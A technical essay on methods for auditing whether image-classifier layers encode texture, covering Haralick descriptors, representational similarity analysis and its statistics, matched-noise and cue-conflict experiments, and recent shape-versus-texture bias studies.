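The Haralick RDM usually combines several descriptors, so the auditor has to decide how much weight to give each one. Dividing each descriptor by its standard deviation over the images makes them contribute equally to the average squared distance, but a property measured by two descriptors still counts twice. For example, when all images have the same grey-level variance, contrast and correlation are the same measurement with opposite signs. In an RDM built from contrast, correlation, energy and homogeneity, that measurement would supply half of the average squared distance.

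Whitening removes this double counting by rescaling the independent directions in which the descriptors vary so that all have the same variance, but it also magnifies trivial differences. If two standardised descriptors correlate at −0.98, one combination of them has a variance of 1.98 and the other 0.02. Whitening multiplies the weight of the second combination relative to the first by 99, though the second may reflect little more than how the analyst binned the grey levels.

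It seems better to keep one RDM per descriptor and fit the weights by regression. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain why this calls for *squared* Euclidean distances, which add up over independent dimensions. If two images differ by 3 in one feature and by 4 in another, the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, while the plain distance is 5, not 7. Squared distances therefore suit regression's assumption that the layer's RDM is a weighted sum of the descriptor RDMs. The weights should not be negative, because rescaling a feature can never make a difference in that feature reduce the distance between two images. Fitted weights also reflect chance properties of the image set, so the auditor should test them on images not used in the fitting.

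### Uncertainty about the images

A set of 100 images gives 4,950 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each pair shares an image with 196 others. For two unrelated descriptors with normally distributed values, the chance correlation between their squared distances has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), or 0.05 with 100 images. By this estimate, the partial correlation of 0.14 is about three standard deviations from zero. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.014, and 0.14 would be ten standard errors from zero.

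Cui and colleagues tested their regression residuals for this kind of dependence and found no serious correlation. But even weak dependence matters when each pair is linked to so many others. If linked pairs had a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the estimate would be almost eleven times as large as for independent pairs.

Schütt and colleagues solve this by resampling images instead of pairs. The analyst draws 100 images from the set with replacement, builds new RDMs from the draw, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the scores estimates how much the result would change with new images. Because some images appear more than once in a draw, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs match an image with itself. These pairs have a distance of zero in every RDM and would inflate the correlation, so the analyst has to leave them out. If images come in groups, such as tissue patches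 from the same patient, it makes sense to resample whole groups.

An auditor who wants a conclusion about an architecture, and not only one trained copy, should also resample networks trained from different random starts. These take the place of the human subjects in a brain study. Schütt and colleagues found that resampling both factors at once counts the variance from noise and interactions three times. To correct this, they also resample each factor separately and compute

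$$2(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{networks}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{images}})-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}.$$

Suppose the true variances, in some small unit, are 1 for networks, 4 for images and 2 for their interaction. Resampling networks gives 3, resampling images gives 6, and resampling both gives 11. The formula returns 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, the correct total.

Picking the best result adds another bias. An audit of 50 layers and four descriptors produces 200 scores, and the highest of 200 independent chance scores would lie about 2.7 standard deviations above zero on average. The bias is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are similar. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the image labels many times, recording the highest score over all comparisons after each shuffle, and comparing the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. This removes the advantage that deeper networks get from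 having more layers to search. Like any label shuffling, it leaves confounds such as category in place.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Label shuffling tests whether the layer and the descriptor are related at all. To find out whether training produced that relationship, the auditor needs the score of the same layer with random weights. That score may be high, because probes of tumour classifiers recover texture from random networks almost as well as from trained ones.

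The untrained layer can also serve as the control in a partial correlation. Suppose the correlation with texture is 0.40 for the trained layer and 0.35 for the untrained layer, and the two layers correlate with each other at 0.70. The partial correlation between the trained layer and texture is then 0.23. This estimates how much of the match goes beyond what the architecture and the images already provide. It does not measure how much texture the trained layer encodes, because a network can use a statistic that its architecture provides without training.

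The result also depends on how the auditor randomises the network. In the first block of Cui and colleagues' test, uncorrected RSA identified 88% of the related pairs when the random networks had shuffled weights, but only 18% when they had added noise. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the trained network's weights, whereas a fresh initialisation also changes their distribution. An audit should use several random networks of each kind, because a single one could be unusually similar or dissimilar to the descriptor by chance.

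### Recent comparisons of similarity measures

RSA and CKA are two of more than 100 published ways to compare representations, and several recent studies have tested which ones distinguish networks best. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 vision models from several families, such as convolutional networks and transformers, and scored each measure by d′, the gap between average similarity within families and average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored highest, at 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, scored 3.59. Procrustes alignment, which rotates one set of activations onto the other, scored 3.03, and linear regression from one network to the other scored 2.02.

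However, separating families is a questionable goal for an audit. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* also compared the networks' behaviour, including which images they misclassified. Behaviour clearly separated trained from untrained networks (a d′ of at least 1.68 on average) but barely separated architectures (at most 0.61). Procrustes similarities tracked behaviour best, with a correlation of 0.70, followed by CKA (0.66) and RSA (0.53). The correlation for linear regression was 0.30. Regression also hardly distinguished trained from untrained networks (a d′ of 0.55, against 3.73 for Procrustes), because a flexible enough mapping can predict an untrained network from a trained one.

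These results favour RSA over regression for comparing whole networks. They also suggest caution when comparing texture scores between architectures, because RSA is sensitive to architectural differences that may have little effect on what the networks do.

No measure performs best in every setting. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes the measures as not interchangeable and says they often conflict. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used a public benchmark with 14 architectures, seven datasets and 24 existing measures, and found that performance depends heavily on the task. Earlier work had reported that networks become more alike as they get larger, even across images and text. Gröger and colleagues found that, after calibration against shuffled labels, this well-known trend largely disappeared for measures that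 use all the distances, but the networks' nearest neighbours for each image still overlapped significantly. An auditor could similarly count how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer are also among its ten nearest in Haralick's descriptors. With 1,000 images, chance agreement would be about 1%.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of similarity measure matters less than the earlier discussion suggests. They prove that if two networks solve the same hard enough task with no spare units, and a linear map (plus a constant) relates their activations in two adjacent layers, then their individual units must also match. Loose and strict measures therefore agree under those conditions. Ordinary classifiers have many spare units, so it's unclear how closely they meet the conditions. The theorem also applies only to networks that solve the same task.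 Because Haralick's descriptors don't solve a task, the theorem gives no reason to expect different measures to agree about how much texture a layer encodes.

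## Images built to separate texture from shape and spectrum

Experimenters who make their own images can avoid the limits of regression by changing one property and holding the others fixed. Neuroscientists have done this by pairing textures with matched noise, and machine learning researchers have done it by giving one object the texture of another.

### Noise with the same spectrum

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a frequency, a direction, an amplitude and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The squared amplitudes make up the image's power spectrum. Randomising the phases while keeping every amplitude produces spectrally matched noise. The noise is as coarse as the original texture and has the same dominant directions, but no sharp edges, because an edge appears only where the phases of many waves align.

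Haralick's contrast and correlation can't distinguish a texture from its matched noise. Both depend only on the mean, which the noise preserves, and on R(d), the average product of grey levels d pixels apart. For a row of N pixels that wraps around at the ends,

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_f |X(f)|^2\, e^{2\pi i f d/N},$$

where |X(f)| is the amplitude at frequency f. The phases don't appear in the formula, so randomising them leaves R(d) unchanged, and with it contrast and correlation (apart from effects of the border and of binning the grey levels). Homogeneity and energy depend on the whole table of pairs, so they can change. The invented texture below has a few sharp edges, and its noise has many small steps:

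| Share of pairs that differ by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Contrast | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1 | 0.96 |
| Noise | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 1 | 0.62 |

An auditor could include each texture's matched noise image in the image set. In the contrast RDM, the distance between each texture and its noise would be zero, so a layer that puts them far apart must respond to something contrast doesn't measure.

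A single layer of filters has nearly the same limitation, since a linear filter's mean squared output also depends only on R(d). Averaging rectified outputs can distinguish the texture from the noise because it uses the outputs' sizes instead of their squares. In the table, the average absolute difference is 0.2 for the texture and 0.8 for the noise, so a rectified difference filter would respond more strongly to the noise.

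### AlexNet and visual area V2

V2 is the area of visual cortex that receives most of its input from V1. Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues recorded from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 while macaque monkeys viewed synthetic textures from 15 families, along with matched noise. For each neuron they computed a modulation index,

$$M = \frac{r_{\text{texture}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{noise}}},$$

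where r is the strength of the response. The average was about 0 in V1 and 0.12 in V2, which corresponds to a response about 27% stronger to texture than to noise. The spectrum can't explain this difference, so V2 must be sensitive to higher-order statistics.

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020), in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, computed the same index for AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used 225 textures and 225 noise images, and also replaced the trained weights with random ones:

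| System | First layer or V1 | Second layer or V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey neurons | about 0 | about 0.12 |
| AlexNet, trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, random second layer | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| AlexNet, both layers random | −0.02 | 0.01 |

In the trained first layer, 11% of units had a positive index, compared with 94% in the second. We would expect the first layer's slight preference for noise because its rectified filters receive a few sharp edges in one case and many small steps in the other.

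This result can be reconciled with the tumour studies, where random weights recovered Haralick's descriptors almost as well as trained ones, because the matched noise preserves two of those descriptors, contrast and correlation. The findings are consistent if the architecture provides the second-order statistics and training provides much of the sensitivity to anything beyond them.

Because the index averages the strength of responses, it can miss information that a layer encodes. If half the units preferred texture with an index of 0.2 and the other half preferred noise with an index of −0.2, the average would be zero even though the pattern of activations separated texture from noise perfectly. AlexNet's trained fifth layer averages only 0.01, yet Laskar and colleagues found 103 units in it whose average index for each family closely followed V2's. A random layer may likewise encode more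 than its average suggests.

They searched for such subsets in every layer. On held-out images from the same families used for the selection, the rank correlation with V2 across the 15 families was 0.03 for units from the first layer, 0.80 for the second and 0.97 for the fourth. When the researchers held out whole families, the second layer's correlation fell to 0.46, below the threshold of about 0.52 for significance with 15 families. The selection of 103 units from thousands therefore appears to be fitted to the particular textures.

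In VGG-16, the close match appeared only at the third pooling stage, where a unit receives input from a region 44 pixels wide. That region is 39 pixels wide in AlexNet's second layer and 16 in VGG-16's. An auditor who compares texture scores between architectures should therefore match layers by the size of this region rather than by layer number.

### Distance tables without the noise

Parthasarathy and Simoncelli (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model*, applied RSA to the same 103 V2 neurons. Their model, V2Net, has a fixed first stage of oriented filters and a second stage of 60 learned filters. They trained it without labels to make its responses vary little within a texture photograph and a lot between photographs. They averaged the responses to each of the 15 families and computed correlation distances between the averages. V2Net's RDM had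 a Spearman correlation of 0.658 with V2's, while the best layers of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, reached 0.410 and 0.405.

V2Net may well be the better model of V2, but the RDMs in this comparison cover only the 15 texture families and leave out the matched noise that made the recordings valuable. Different textures have different spectra, so some or all of the 0.658 could come from the spectrum. An RDM with 30 rows, one for each texture and one for each matched noise, would have tested this. The score of the fixed first stage alone would also have tested it, but Parthasarathy and Simoncelli don't list that score.

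A separate experiment gives some evidence that V2Net uses higher-order structure as well as the spectrum. It classified natural photographs of 11 materials with 67.4% accuracy after training on ordinary photographs, and 51.5% after training on phase-scrambled ones. For some materials, though, the spectrum was nearly enough.

Spectrum can carry information about object category. Long and Konkle (2018), in *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours*, gave AlexNet 120 pictures of large and small animals and objects, along with silhouettes, phase-scrambled versions and "texforms", which keep texture and coarse form but are hard to recognise. They tested how much of the match between AlexNet and human object-selective cortex each altered set accounted for. In the early layers, the phase-scrambled pictures accounted for much of it and the silhouettes for little. The silhouettes accounted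 for more than the phase-scrambled pictures only in the last layer.

The scrambled pictures of large objects also clustered together, which Long and Konkle attribute to strong vertical and horizontal frequencies. Because of this unintended second-order confound, a layer that measured only the spectrum would partly reproduce the brain's division between large and small objects.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

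Matched noise separates texture from spectrum but contains no objects. To separate texture from shape, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. They then used style transfer, an extension of the Gram-matrix method for generating textures, to make 1,280 images that keep the layout of an object but match the Gram matrices of a texture.

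People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. The networks' answers came from the same list. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture:

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised photographs | 81% |

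For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. When trained on these images, the same architecture learned to rely on shape, so its earlier reliance on texture was not a necessary result of convolution.

This kind of image set solves the problem of the cats, dogs, aeroplanes and ships, where the distances in contrast and elongation correlated at 0.66. Suppose an auditor combines each of 16 shapes with each of 16 textures, which gives 256 images. One RDM records whether two images differ in shape and another whether they differ in texture. The correlation between them is −0.06, so there is almost nothing to regress out. (It isn't exactly zero because no two images share both.)

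The auditor still has to compute Haralick's descriptors from the finished images, because matching Gram matrices doesn't guarantee the same co-occurrence table and the object's outline adds its own edges.

### Shape in the layers of networks that choose texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of the texture bias to the training images. Networks usually train on random crops, which often cut off an object's outline but leave its texture. With larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing convolution with attention made little difference to shape bias (20.2%, against 23.2% for a comparable ResNet-50).

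They also trained linear probes on frozen networks to predict either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Layer | Shape probe | Texture probe |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% |

Shape was easier to decode than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, but the same network gave the shape's label for only 19.3% of the images and the texture's label for 32.1%. Shape became harder to decode in the fully connected layers that follow, so the network seems to discard some shape information before it classifies the image.

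The gap between 77.9% and 19.3% overstates how much information the network leaves unused. The probe was trained on cue-conflict images, while AlexNet's final layers were trained only on ordinary photographs and may handle cue-conflict images badly. This difference is less likely to explain the order of the two cues, because the change in image style affects both.

The probes show why an audit can't establish what a network uses from one of its layers alone. With the shape probe attached to its last convolutional layer, AlexNet mostly answers "cat" to a cat with elephant skin, and with the texture probe it mostly answers "elephant". The two classifiers have identical activations up to that layer, so they have the same RDM, the same correlation with Haralick's descriptors, and the same value for any other score computed from that layer, although one decides by shape and the other by texture.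 A concept-vector sensitivity does take the later layers into account, but it describes only the effect of a small step in activation space.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) repainted object photographs with five textures. They then measured how well each unit's activations correlated between pictures with the same shape and between pictures with the same texture. They estimated that 349 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture. After training on stylised photographs, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

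These figures are calculated from average correlations, not by counting units. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) gives the formula, which puts the average shape correlation, the average texture correlation and the number 1 through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into positive shares. A layer with no correlation for either cue would still get 21% "shape neurons" and 21% "texture neurons". If Islam and colleagues averaged in the same way, their 349 and 692 correspond to correlations of about −0.06 for shape and 0.63 for texture. The negative value isn't evidence that shape is absent, because two pictures with the same shape always had different textures, which pushes the shape correlation of a texture-driven unit towards −0.25.

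Islam and colleagues got better evidence from a second test, in which they froze the network and trained a small add-on to outline the object. The add-on could recover shape even from early layers, and recovered more from late ones. In one example, a network trained on stylised photographs labels a bird correctly although the add-on recovers only part of its outline, so a network evidently doesn't need a complete representation of a shape to choose its label.

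The features a layer encodes still give some indication of which features the network uses. Across 624 ImageNet networks, Oliveira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between shape bias in the networks' answers and the share of shape in the layer before the output, which accounts for 44% of the variance. An auditor who ranked many networks by this layer score would do much better than chance, but could easily misjudge any one network.

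### Photographs, drawings and sketches

RSA can also suggest that a network generalises when its classifications show that it doesn't. In *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) depicted 42 objects in photographs, in line drawings without colour or most of the surface texture, and in highly simplified sketches. People recognised nearly all of them, but VGG-16 did well on the photographs and poorly on the drawings and sketches.

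Even so, the RDMs for photographs and drawings were very similar in the intermediate layers. They became much less similar after the fourth of five pooling layers. Training on stylised photographs largely restored the similarity in the late layers and improved recognition of drawings, but not of sketches.

Singer and colleagues then kept every weight up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained only the later layers on drawings. Recognition of drawings rose to about the level for photographs, so the intermediate layers had already encoded enough information to recognise a drawing, but the original later layers had not used it. The retraining is stronger evidence for this than the RDMs are. The photographs showed objects cut out from their backgrounds, so a photograph and its drawing shared the object's size and position as well as its shape, and size and position alone could make two RDMs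 agree. An untrained VGG-16 would show how much of the similarity they explain, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the claim, widely accepted after 2018, that ImageNet networks rely on texture. They point out that the texture in cue-conflict images brings colours and pieces of outline with it, and that it covers more area than the shape because it fills the background as well as the object. In the original experiment, people also answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

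Instead of setting cues against each other, they removed one at a time from 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. To suppress texture they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. To suppress shape they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They removed colour by converting to grey. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures:

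| Observer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling small pieces did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The transformer and the modern ResNet-50 scored similarly, which suggests that training matters more here than the choice between attention and convolution.

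These results and the earlier ones can both be true, because a network can prefer texture without relying on it. For example, a network might give each category 2 points for matching texture and 1 point for matching shape. An ordinary cat image would score 3 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, so the network would still answer "cat" if either cue were removed. A cat with elephant skin would score 2 for "elephant" and 1 for "cat". This network would therefore have a texture bias of 100% in the cue-conflict test but lose no accuracy when texture is removed.

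The two sides also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as texture, including a picture filled with bottles, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the shapes of parts as local shape, so a network that recognises cats by patches of ear and whisker could be evidence for either side.

I also doubt that the percentages can rank the cues, because the image changes did not remove equal amounts of each cue. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. The measures of remaining texture are capped at 100%, so they would not show any texture that those edges add.

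The choice of categories also affects the results. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16 broad ones, accuracy fell to an average of 62% of its original level after texture suppression and 24% after local shape was removed. Losing local shape still did more damage, but classifiers that lose 38% of their accuracy without texture can hardly be called independent of it.

Suppression is practical for a Haralick audit because an auditor can measure its effect on texture. One of the texture measures is the average variance of grey levels in small windows, which Burgert and colleagues credit to Haralick's 1973 paper. An auditor could compute contrast and homogeneity before and after filtering in the same way, then relate the change in these descriptors to the change in the network's predictions.

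### Tests from 2026

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often can't tell what the textures in the cue-conflict images are. Agreement between observers was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Networks also have trouble with these images. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 labels, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21%, and neither in the remaining 75%. Restricting the choice to a short list raised the shape and texture figures to 20% and 30%. By the usual formula, the same networks looking at the same images would have an average shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the short list.

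The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images. Each contains one clear cue, either a shape from a category such as clocks or a texture from a category such as strawberries. A model's score depends on how high it ranks the correct label among all the labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

Kim and colleagues chose categories that either shape or texture alone would identify, and the two cues no longer compete within an image. The result of 0.49 therefore means that ResNet-50 recognises distinctive textures about as well as distinctive shapes. It does not show which cue the network would follow when they conflict, as in a cat with elephant skin, so the drop from 0.77 does not mean that the earlier result was simply an error.

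REFINED-BIAS separates a network's preference for a cue from its ability to recognise that cue, which the cue-conflict ratio can't do. When the researchers stored networks' weights with fewer and fewer bits, the cue-conflict test indicated a growing preference for shape, but REFINED-BIAS showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture.

Researchers still use cue conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) built a new conflict set from small ImageNet photographs and found that standard image networks still classified mostly by texture, while language-guided training moved them markedly towards shape. The texture finding is open to the same objections as the 2018 work. Other methods support the finding about language guidance, since CLIP's results were closest to people's in the suppression experiment and CLIP relied more on shape than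 texture on REFINED-BIAS.

### Satellite images and tissue

How much texture matters also depends on what the network classifies. Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression experiment with ResNet-50 networks trained on everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. On everyday photographs, removing local shape again reduced accuracy most. Smoothing away texture substantially reduced accuracy on all five satellite and aerial datasets, where categories such as farmland have a typical surface but no typical outline.

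In the medical collections, losing colour usually did the most harm. Losing texture had a moderate effect for tissue and blood cells and a small one for skin lesions and retinas. Auditing a tissue classifier with only Haralick's grey-level descriptors could therefore miss the cue the network depends on most.
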